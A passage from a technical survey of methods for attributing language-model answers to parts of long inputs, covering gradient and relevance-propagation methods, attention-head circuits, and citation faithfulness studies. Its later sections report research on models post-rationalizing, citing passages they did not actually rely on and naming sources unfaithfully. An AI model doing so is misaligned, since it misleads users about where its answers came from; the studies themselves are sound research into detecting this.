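where x₁ is 1 if the word "sixty" is present in the schedule and 0 if it is absent, and x₂ does the same for a comma. With both present, σ is already 0.993, so its curve is nearly flat.

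| | "sixty" | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in F when the token is removed | 3.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 3.96 | 0.50 |

Gradient times input ranks the comma above the word that decides the answer, and repetition makes this worse. If a second "sixty" feeds into the same unit, the slope for each copy falls to about 0.00001, so the gradient misses repeated evidence, as leave-one-out does. Integrated gradients, by contrast, give each copy a score of 1.99.

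Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) that integrated gradients can fail too. In their example, a unit outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 if this is positive and zero otherwise. The slope is zero all along the path from a baseline of (−1, −1) to an input of (0, 0), so both inputs score zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output. But the output is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to explain. The example mainly shows that the scores depend on the baseline, and no baseline is obviously right for text. An embedding of all zeros, or one halfway between zero and "sixty", does not represent any word the model has processed.

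### Memory and noise

A backward pass needs values from every layer, so its memory use grows with the model's depth as well as the input's length. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some layers' outputs and recomputing the rest, which takes a second forward pass. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) states that memory use with checkpointing is proportional to the square root of the number of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B at 100,000 tokens, this means storing about 5 gigabytes of layer outputs instead of 26, plus the values inside the layers being recomputed.

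Depth also adds noise. The gradient is a product of the slopes of all the layers, and a small change in the input slightly alters many of these slopes. The gradient can therefore change a lot while the output barely changes, an effect called gradient shattering. A longer input adds irrelevant tokens, any of which may score high by chance. In the test with five planted instructions, gradients had a precision of only 0.06.

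### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. It starts with the output token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, and uses this number as the token's relevance. At each step, it divides each number's relevance among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit computes 2 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 4 and has a relevance of 4, its inputs receive 6 and −2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the relevance in every layer should then add up to the original logit.

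Transformers contain steps that do not divide so neatly. AttnLRP handles them with these rules:

1. A function with one input and one output, such as an activation function, passes all its relevance to that input.
2. Normalization rescales a token's vector to a standard size. AttnLRP treats the scale as a constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged.
3. An attention head multiplies weights by values. Each product's relevance goes half to the weight and half to the value.
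4. The softmax turns scores x_i into weights s_i. If the weights have relevance R_i, each score receives x_i(R_i − s_i ΣR_j).

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 5 and 10. Its output is 4 + 2 = 6. If the output's relevance is also 6, the two values receive 2 and 1, and the two weights also receive 2 and 1. Attention scores of 1.386 and 0 would produce these weights. The softmax rule then gives the first score a relevance of 1.386 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55 and the second a relevance of 0. The negative relevance makes sense because more attention to the first token would pull the output from 6 towards 5.

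But the softmax received a relevance of 3 and passed only −0.55 on to its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a bias term, a constant that belongs to no token. They count this relevance as preserved, but acknowledge that the inputs' share no longer adds up to the total. Most earlier rules that forced the totals to match could become numerically unstable. A matching total would also be weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since assigning the whole logit to a single comma would produce one too.

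With checkpointing, AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters by replacing the lowest-scored tokens first, then the highest-scored tokens first in a second run. They measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, which is larger when the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Area between the curves | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
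|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Earlier relevance rules | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On Wikipedia, gradient times input was within the margin of error of random scores. AttnLRP did best on both tasks, though combining attention with gradients came close on Wikipedia. The earlier rules passed no relevance through the softmax, so AttnLRP's new softmax rule may account for part of its lead over them.

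Later work has extended and questioned LRP. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the graph of operations that software records for computing gradients, so the rules don't have to be rewritten for each model. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes positional attribution as missing from LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) concerns cases where LRP and leave-one-out disagree. Disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, because leave-one-out misses evidence that is repeated in the input.

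### HETA and second derivatives

A second derivative measures how fast the slope itself changes. In the saturation example, "sixty" has a slope of only 0.27 but a second derivative of −2.6, while the comma's second derivative is zero. HETA uses this to find tokens that the gradient underrates. Its score for token i is

$$M_i\,(0.5\,S_i+0.5\,I_i).$$

M_i measures attention from the token to the answer through all the layers, taking the size of the value vectors into account. S_i measures the second derivatives. I_i is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. None of the three can be negative, so the score doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the answer.

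Second derivatives also have blind spots, since they too are zero in Pramanik and colleagues' example of a flat unit. The researchers present S_i as capturing interactions between tokens, but their formula for estimating it keeps only second derivatives with respect to a single token. The definition in the paper's appendix also includes the other tokens.

Still, the second derivatives seem to help, since replacing them with squared gradients lowered the AOPC from 0.61 to 0.52 on inputs of 512 tokens. HETA's lead over other methods depends heavily on the measure. On a test that perturbs tokens according to their scores, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients 1.87 with GPT-J on texts where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". When tokens were deleted instead, the AOPC was 0.60 for HETA and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

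For longer inputs, Pramanik and colleagues split the text into windows of 512 tokens that overlap by half. They also tried a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the main directions of the second derivatives.

| Inputs of 2,048 tokens | AOPC | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.58 | 1,230 |
| Windows | 0.54 | 690 |
| Windows and low-rank approximation | 0.55 | 580 |

The fall from 0.58 to 0.54 is small, given a standard deviation of up to 0.04 across three runs. The runtimes are harder to believe, because the masking term needs a separate prediction for every masked token. An A100 at peak speed would take more than two and a half minutes to run 2,048 full passes of GPT-J, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. A second table reports about 1.3 seconds per example for GPT-J at this length, so the timed code can't have run a full pass for each token.

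Splitting the input into windows is most harmful when the evidence is spread out. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windowing may miss interactions across several windows. A window of 512 tokens is less than a page of the lawyer's contract, so the definition on page 12 and the price clause on page 90 would never share one. HETA also rescales M_i to add up to one within each window, so a window of boilerplate gets as much total M_i weight as the window with the evidence, and only HETA's other two terms can distinguish the two. An input of 2,048 tokens has seven windows, but one of 100,000 would have about 390. The published averages don't show whether accuracy fell more when the evidence was far from the answer.

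An input of 2,048 tokens is about three pages of the contract. A window of a million tokens is nearly 500 times as long.

### Scoring a whole answer at once

HETA scores one answer token at a time, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens. Plain gradients need only one backward pass for the whole answer, because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. AttnLRP's rules could also start from all the answer tokens together, since each rule adds up the relevance it receives.

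Pan and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, ran existing methods separately for each answer token and averaged the scores. They report that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for an output of 5,000 tokens and ran out of memory on most of their inputs, even with 400 gigabytes. Part of the memory use may come from the implementation, because the points along the integration path can be computed one after another.

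Their own method, FlashTrace, measures how much of an internal vector y comes from a contribution z:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1\bigr),$$

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0.5), the result is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. This formula is not linear, so scoring each answer token separately takes one run per token. FlashTrace adds up the answer tokens' vectors first. In an attention head, the contribution of source token j to answer token i is α_ij times a vector v_j that doesn't depend on i. The total contribution is therefore v_j times the sum of the weights, and the software computes v_j only once.

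FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds for an output of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest existing method in the test took more than 38 minutes. It loses some accuracy because it adds together contributions to different answer tokens, and these can cancel. On questions that require several steps, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and a version that traced every token separately took 11.2 seconds. To compare their accuracy, the test masked the top-scored tokens and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability, where lower is better. FlashTrace scored 0.128 and the slower version scored 0.116.

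*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses saturation. It runs the model on the original input and on a reference input in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces every token to be explained. A single backward pass then uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. For "sixty" in the saturation example, this gives 3.95, the exact effect of removing it. When two inputs to a multiplication both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. The scores can be positive or negative and add up exactly to the difference in log-probability between the two runs.

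That difference measures the effect of removing all the text at once. As with Shapley values, the total is close to zero if the model didn't need the text. The reference, thousands of identical markers in a row, is also unlike any normal input.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest area under the masking curve on 10 of 13 tasks. The test favors it somewhat, because the masking uses the same marker as DeltaTrace and ends at the same reference input. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP recovered every supporting fact for 42 of 48 questions (87.5%), DeltaTrace for 41 (85.4%) and FlashTrace for 36 (75%).

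AttnLRP's results also depend on which tokens are ranked. In a task that traces a value through a chain of variables, Pan and colleagues found only 21% of the evidence tokens in the tenth that AttnLRP ranked highest. Liang and colleagues found 83% on the same task, but they ranked only the tokens in the passage, not the rest of the prompt. AttnLRP probably assigned much of the relevance to the question and instructions, which may well have affected the answer but don't show a user its source.

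These tests used short inputs. Pan and colleagues mostly used 1,024 tokens, with one further test on HotpotQA at up to 4,096. Their timing runs reached 5,000 input tokens with 100 output tokens, or 100 input tokens with 5,000 output tokens. Liang and colleagues reused the released examples, so their retrieval tests also had about 1,024 tokens. DeltaTrace processes attention in small blocks, and its memory use grows only in proportion to length, so it could in principle run on the lawyer's whole contract. But nobody has checked whether its highest scores would fall on the right clause at that length.

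## Tracing attention heads and circuits across long inputs

Even with correct scores for every clause, the lawyer would not know how the model got from the contract to its answer. If the schedule scores highest, the model may have copied "60" from it, or it may first have identified the question as being about spare parts and then searched for a matching exception. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to distinguish such cases by finding the internal components that carry the information. These are mainly attention heads and the neurons of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention layers.

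### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher could run the model on the lawyer's contract and on a copy with 45 days instead of 60 in the schedule. Both have the same number of tokens, so every value in one run has a counterpart in the other. Suppose the logit of "60" is 5 higher than that of "45" for the original and 5 lower for the copy. The researcher then reruns the original, replacing one head's output with the same head's output from the copy. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 2, the head accounts for 3 of the 10 points that separate the two runs.

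The heads this method finds depend on what differs between the two texts. Changing the number reveals heads that carry it. Changing the product line in the question, so that the general rule of 90 days applies, reveals heads that help the model choose between clause 14.2 and the schedule.

A circuit is a set of components that together account for a behavior. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) look for one by ranking components by their individual effects. They keep the fewest top-ranked components that preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, and set the others to zero or to an average value. This ranking has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because if two heads both carry the number, patching either one alone may change little.

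Patching M components separately takes M forward passes, and the attention work in each pass grows with the square of the input's length, as Jantsch and colleagues point out. Patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on a 100,000-token input means processing about 102 million tokens, roughly as many as leave-one-out on 1,000 passages. Patching each of the model's feed-forward neurons would take about 450,000 passes, and patching each head separately at each of 1,000 passages would take about a million.

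Patching heads only at the answer's tokens takes much less compute, because the model can reuse its stored keys and values for all the earlier text. But it would miss a head that moves "60" from the schedule to the word "notice" in the question, where a later head reads it. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches at once using gradients, which can be misleading where the model is saturated.

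### Retrieval heads

A small share of attention heads seems to do most of the copying from distant text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these retrieval heads and identify them with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They insert a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and ask a question that the model can answer only by repeating the needle. Each time the model writes a token from the needle, a head gets credit if its highest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. A head that gets credit for nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9.

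Wu and colleagues averaged these scores over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, ten positions and 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. They counted every head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models they tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

One needle was the claim that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. With some of the retrieval heads switched off, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, the model made up a different answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Switching off 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50%, while switching off random heads had much less effect.

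The effect on ordinary questions was smaller. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about news articles too recent to be in its training data. When they switched off retrieval heads, its F1 score fell by 9.2% in one case and 23.1% in another, presumably because the number of heads differed. The model could still answer many of the questions, so other heads must also carry information from the text.

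When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, switching off retrieval heads made little difference on three standard benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that these answers came mostly from knowledge stored in the model's weights. As a rough test, the lawyer could switch off the retrieval heads and ask again. If the model still answers "60 days", it may not have needed the contract. But the results on news articles show that other heads could also have carried the answer to the output.

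Retrieval heads can also help diagnose errors. When the model made up an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink. When it copied the wrong text, they were active but attended to the wrong place. Further training hardly changes which heads do the copying. The heads' scores in a base model and its later versions had a correlation above 0.8, so a researcher may not need to repeat the search for each version. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1.

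### Heads that retrieve without copying

The answer "every 18 months" in the price example appears on neither of the two pages it depends on, so no head could get credit for copying it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measure how much each head adds to the answer's logit. For a head that gives token j an attention weight of α_j, the contribution is

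$$\varphi_j=\alpha_j\;u^{\top}W v_j,$$

where v_j is the token's value vector, W is the matrix that turns the head's values into its output, and u is the direction in the model's internal representation that raises the logit of the answer token.

In one illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". The first gives the phrase a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3. A method based on attention weights would therefore pick the wrong head.

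A head's score is its total contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. This subtraction removes heads that favor the answer wherever they attend. Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require understanding the needle, not just repeating it. They switched off each selected head by replacing its query with an average one, so its attention no longer depended on the current question. ROUGE-L measures how closely the answer's wording matches the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

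| Heads switched off in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| Top 50 by copying, as in Wu and colleagues | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by contribution to the logit | 0.000 |

Switching off the heads chosen by the new score also severely damaged performance in the other five models, which had between 12 and 32 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-27B, however, choosing heads by attention alone did more damage. Switching off 20 heads chosen this way lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by their contribution.

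Switching off heads that raise the answer's logit could hurt performance whether or not those heads retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues switched off heads that also contributed strongly to the answer's logit, but from text outside the needle, and performance stayed close to normal. With the top 50 heads found by the original test switched off instead, Qwen3-8B could still do simple sums and answer general-knowledge questions. But its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 0.55 to 0.08, which shows that these heads matter for more than the test used to find them.

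These experiments are stronger evidence for the selected heads as a group than for the ranking of individual heads. The score counts only what a head adds directly to the output, so it misses heads that pass information to later heads. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching. The NoLiMa inputs had only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

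The heads a researcher finds also depend on the task. *DySCO* (2026) uses heads selected by how much they attend from the question to the context in realistic long inputs. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, fewer than 2% of the 1,536 heads in a Qwen3-VL model scored above 0.6 on a scale where the lowest-scoring head is 0 and the highest is 1. One of the best heads for text was the worst for images.

### Attribution graphs

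An attribution graph breaks down a single prediction into features and the links between them. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal values that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as "large". Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. As Draye and colleagues describe it, there are three steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the feed-forward layers. It represents each token with a few active features from a long list, and approximates the layers' outputs as weighted sums of these features.
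2. Run the model on the prompt and hold its attention weights and normalization factors fixed. The remaining paths between two features are then linear, so a single number gives the direct effect of one on the other.
3. Remove weak features and links. Draye and colleagues keep the features that make up 80% of the effect on the output and the links that make up 95% of the total effect between features.

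The number in step 2 is

$$a=f^{\top}J\,g,$$

where f is the vector that the earlier feature adds to the model's internal representation, J is the linear map from that point to the later feature, and g is the vector that determines how strongly the later feature responds. The result is exact only for the linear model. Because the transcoder is itself an approximation, the graph may also miss part of the original computation.

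For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', a graph for a version of GPT-2 had 459 features before pruning and 82 after. Features for "large" connected directly to the output "small".

A graph that holds the attention weights fixed does not explain why the model attended where it did. For the lawyer's question, it might show that features for "60" in the schedule led to the answer, but it could not show that the model attended to the schedule because the question mentioned spare parts.

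Answering this requires analyzing the queries and keys that produced the weights. Draye and colleagues did this for GPT-2 after training it to use fewer attention links. Five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on "small". Their keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", which suggests that "opposite" helped direct attention to "large". In the original GPT-2, more than 40 heads carried the same share of the effect, and the analysis produced a much more complicated circuit.

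Long prompts remain largely unexplored. According to Rosser and colleagues, many recent studies, including Anthropic's companion paper on attribution graphs, leave inputs of more than 100 tokens to future work. The "large" prompt has about nine tokens, with roughly 50 features per token before pruning. At that rate, an input of 100,000 tokens would have five million features and more than ten trillion possible pairs of features. Training the transcoder is also expensive. Draye and colleagues considered it prohibitive for a model with 7 billion parameters and trained theirs for GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens.

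### Reducing the work

Researchers have tried pruning attention links after the model has computed its queries and keys, training the model to use fewer links, and scoring all the components in one backward pass.

| Method | Longest input tested | Attention links removed | Evidence that behavior was preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | 20,000 tokens | 90% to 99% | Two consecutive output tokens stay the same |
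| Sparse post-training | 8,192 tokens, in a preliminary experiment | About 99.6% | Similar prediction loss and needle accuracy |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Single paragraphs | None | The model itself doesn't change |

### Pruning attention links

Rosser and colleagues' method, Stream, divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block and each attention head, it keeps only the k blocks that appear to receive the most attention. To avoid computing every attention weight, it divides the available text into k stretches and splits each in half. It scores the 2k halves, keeps the k with the highest scores, and repeats until each stretch is a single block. A second search finds the smallest k for which the model still produces two consecutive tokens of its original output.

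This search can discard important text for much the same reason as the coarse-to-fine searches over passages. Stream scores each half using only its first available block. If a half starts with boilerplate, the search may drop the whole half, including the schedule that comes later in it.

In needle tests with Gemma 3 1B, Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links while the path to the needle remained visible. But at 20,000 tokens, keeping 4% of the links leaves about 7,800 links between blocks of 32 tokens in every head. At some settings, the pruned model failed to retrieve needles near the end of inputs longer than 8,000 tokens. Each block keeps the same number of links, so later blocks, which have more preceding text to link to, lose a larger share.

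Rosser and colleagues used the pruned links to trace routes through a 1,000-token input. The model found the needle with k = 6 but not with k = 3, so they subtracted the links kept at k = 3 from those kept at k = 6. This left two apparent routes to the output, one through a pair of intermediate blocks and the other through the last few blocks. Rosser and colleagues do not claim that these routes are causal, and Stream ignores the feed-forward layers. Patching the intermediate blocks would test whether they carry the needle's content.

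Two matching tokens might cover all of a short answer such as "60 days", but only the start of a long one. Rosser and colleagues report that when two tokens matched, the model usually reproduced the rest of its output too. Even so, the pruned model could produce the same answer through a different computation from the original model's.

### Training attention to be sparse

Draye and colleagues give every attention link a gate that either lets information through or blocks it completely. They train the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss below a set limit. If the loss rises above the limit, training automatically puts less weight on closing gates.

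GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its links on texts of 64 tokens, or fewer than ten per head. OLMo-7B used 0.44% on texts of 512 tokens. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. In the preliminary experiment with 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B had a needle accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.918 for an ordinary version given the same further training.

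The resulting circuits were smaller. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behavior on a task that involved copying a string of letters required 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer attention links. Computing how attention heads contribute to an attribution graph took several minutes instead of several hours. The sparse GPT-2 also stopped using the first token as an attention sink after its early layers, which removes a common distraction from its attention patterns.

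But if a head keeps a fixed share of its links, the number it keeps still grows with the square of the input's length. At 0.4%, a head has about 130,000 active links in a text of 8,192 tokens and would have about 20 million at 100,000 tokens. Draye and colleagues describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

The sparse model also differs internally from the original GPT-2. On two tasks, only 40% to 50% of its most important heads were the same as in the original. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues intended this reorganization because they wanted a simpler model. A circuit in the sparse model can therefore explain an answer that the lawyer got from that model, but may not explain the same answer from the original.

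### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method starts with the direction that raises the answer token's logit and carries it backwards through the layers. This gives a target vector for every token at every layer, the direction in which a change there would raise the answer's logit. The score of a head or neuron is the product of its output and the target vector. All the components use the same target vectors, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to score 1,024 heads and 450,000 neurons.

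Inside an attention head, the method sends half of the signal back through the values, a quarter through the queries, and a quarter through the keys. Unlike a basic attribution graph, it can therefore credit a component that influenced where the model attended, though only by a linear approximation.

Jantsch and colleagues checked the scores against real interventions by comparing them with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 200 sentences that name two people, where the model has to predict which of them receives something. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order hardly matters.

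The method took 129 seconds on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds. On short factual statements, the method was only three times faster. If both comparisons had covered all 1,024 heads, the speed-up should have been in the hundreds each time. The timings may therefore be for patching input tokens, since a paragraph has more of them than a short statement. If so, they confirm that patching gets slower as the input grows, but don't measure the time saved on heads.

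Because the method explains the logit of a single token, it can miss heads that suppress other answers. A head that lowers the logit of "90" makes "60" more probable without raising the logit of "60", so the method attributes none of the prediction to that head. The linear approximation also ignores some interactions between components, so it may be less accurate when an answer depends on several heads working together, as it might when the answer combines a definition on page 12 with a clause on page 90.

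For a long contract, a researcher could use these scores to decide which heads to patch. If the overlap found on single sentences also held at 100,000 tokens, patching the 20 highest-ranked heads would cover about 14 of the 20 most important ones. This would take 20 passes instead of 1,024. The patching would also reveal any heads whose scores were misleadingly high.

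## Asking the model which sources it used

The lawyer can ask the model to name the clauses behind its answer instead of deleting text or reading attention weights. This is the explanation most users see, and it takes by far the least computation because the model writes only a few extra tokens, such as "Schedule 3". The lawyer also needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities. In the TracLLM test with planted instructions, however, such citations had a precision of only 0.22.

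### Support and reliance

A cited passage may support a claim without having led to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that receives a document saying Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct, but the answer may have come from the model's training, with the matching source added afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. A reader can't tell which happened because the output would be the same either way.

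A citation can also correctly identify the passage the model used even though that passage doesn't support the answer. For example, the model might wrongly take "60 days" from the price-review clause and cite that clause. Wallat and colleagues wouldn't call this citation faithful, because their definition requires the cited passage to support the answer as well as causally affect it.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models relied on the legal authority they had to apply by changing that authority. The seven downloadable models they tested named the right authority in 67% to 100% of cases. In one task, the model read an excerpt from a US court decision and chose which of five holdings fitted it. When the researchers replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the choice changed in at most 22% of cases. However, the rest of the excerpt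 stayed the same and may have been enough to identify the holding. In a task on non-disclosure agreements, they changed the obligation in question, and 43% to 50% of the verdicts changed. Two obligations can have the same correct verdict, so some of the unchanged verdicts were probably right.

### When the citation comes after the claim

Some systems write the whole answer first and then look for sources in a separate step. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, because the second step doesn't reflect how the model produced the answer.

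The citations may still support the answer. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations afterwards. They used several datasets, including LongBench-Cite, the benchmark of long documents from *LongCite*. On that benchmark, an advanced system that added citations afterwards included 78% of the reference citations, and one that cited while writing included 65%. Both scored only 12% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which implies that most of their citations were wrong. Across all datasets, human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. The systems also differed in other ways, so timing may not explain the gap.

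Even a model that cites sources as it writes usually adds each citation after the sentence, when the choice of source can no longer affect the claim.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to cite. In one example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. They ran the model with this kind of document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values between the runs. Copying the values for the country's name in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The values for the answer itself mattered less.

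One study concludes that the model relies heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same name. Amplifying the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, so citing and answering seem partly separate. The documents in the study were very short, however. In a contract that mentions "the buyer" on every page, matching names would be a poor guide to the right clause.

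Tang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.7 between the number of correct passages a model cited and the number its attention heads picked out. But they measured attention while the model was writing the citation, so the model could have attended to a passage to cite it without having used it for the answer.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents. They copied a few words from a cited statement into another document and asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the statement, 12% cited the altered document when it was a random one, and 57% did when it was relevant but previously uncited.

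In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with better controls. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

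The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on web text. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the tests differ. Khan and Bhuyan counted all claims, including those that the second answer didn't repeat. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, whereas Command R+ could cite both the altered document and the original.

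The controls show that such a test can easily mislead. When the added words went into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited that passage, compared with 100% of answers without the added words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it might have missed a drop from 14% to 9%.

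They acknowledge that these results can be read another way, because once the passage contains the words of the claim, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. In the Joker example, a summary that mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" arguably supports the answer. An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the article either, since a model that already knew the answer could cite the right article both times.

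### SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablations to reward citations that match what the model relied on. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the full document and E the cited sentences. The reward is

$$\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E).$$

A citation's score is the sum of a necessity score, log p(r | C) − log p(r | C∖E), and a sufficiency score, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), where r is the response, C is the full context and E is the cited text. Suppose the answer "60 days" has a probability of 0.9 with the full contract, 0.2 without the schedule and 0.8 with only the schedule. Citing the schedule then scores 1.50 for necessity and −0.12 for sufficiency, or about 1.39 in total.

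The reward applies to the cited sentences as a group, so it avoids some problems of scoring passages one at a time. In both the Alice and Charlie example and the *Andor* example, citing one passage earns zero and citing both earns 2.2. But the reward can only rank citations that the model proposes. If five clauses repeat the same fact, a citation that omits one of them still earns zero.

For each statement, the model proposes ten citations, about five of them distinct, and the method keeps the one with the highest reward. It rejects citations longer than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model on 2,000 questions to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, so that new answers would not need this extra work. The training inputs had up to 25,600 tokens.

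The selected citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations when those were shorter. Training with this correction raised the F1 score on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered the score to 60.5.

| LongBench-Cite | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
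|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, the starting model | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With the best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| After training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| After training, with the best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| CONTEXTCITE, 32 ablations | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| CONTEXTCITE, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 100.8 |

The total gain is 5.3 points. GPT-4o calculated the benchmark scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, whereas the reward measures whether the model relied on those sentences. The gain therefore doesn't show that the new citations are more faithful, and the benchmark puts CONTEXTCITE at a disadvantage because it looks for the sentences that caused the model to make a statement.

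The reward also gives little guidance when the model doesn't need the document. If the model is just as likely to answer "60 days" without the contract, every citation earns about zero, so the model isn't penalized for citing an irrelevant clause.

Choosing among five citations for one statement takes five passes over almost the whole input and five over the cited sentences. For a 100,000-token input, this means processing about 500,000 tokens, compared with 100 million for leave-one-out on 1,000 passages. After training, the model can cite without these passes.

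### Training a model to report what changed its answer

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test reliance directly. They give a model a question along with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, that points to a known answer. Then they remove the information and ask four more times. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It counts as non-influential if the model rejected the suggested answer when it had the information, or gave that answer at least three times without it. They exclude the remaining cases, where the model gave the suggested answer with the information and exactly twice without it.

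The model must end its answer by naming the information it relied on, or by writing "none". It makes an omission when it fails to name information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when it names information that didn't. A user who suggests an answer can already see whether the model agrees, so the model's statement about its sources is useful only if it also shows whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

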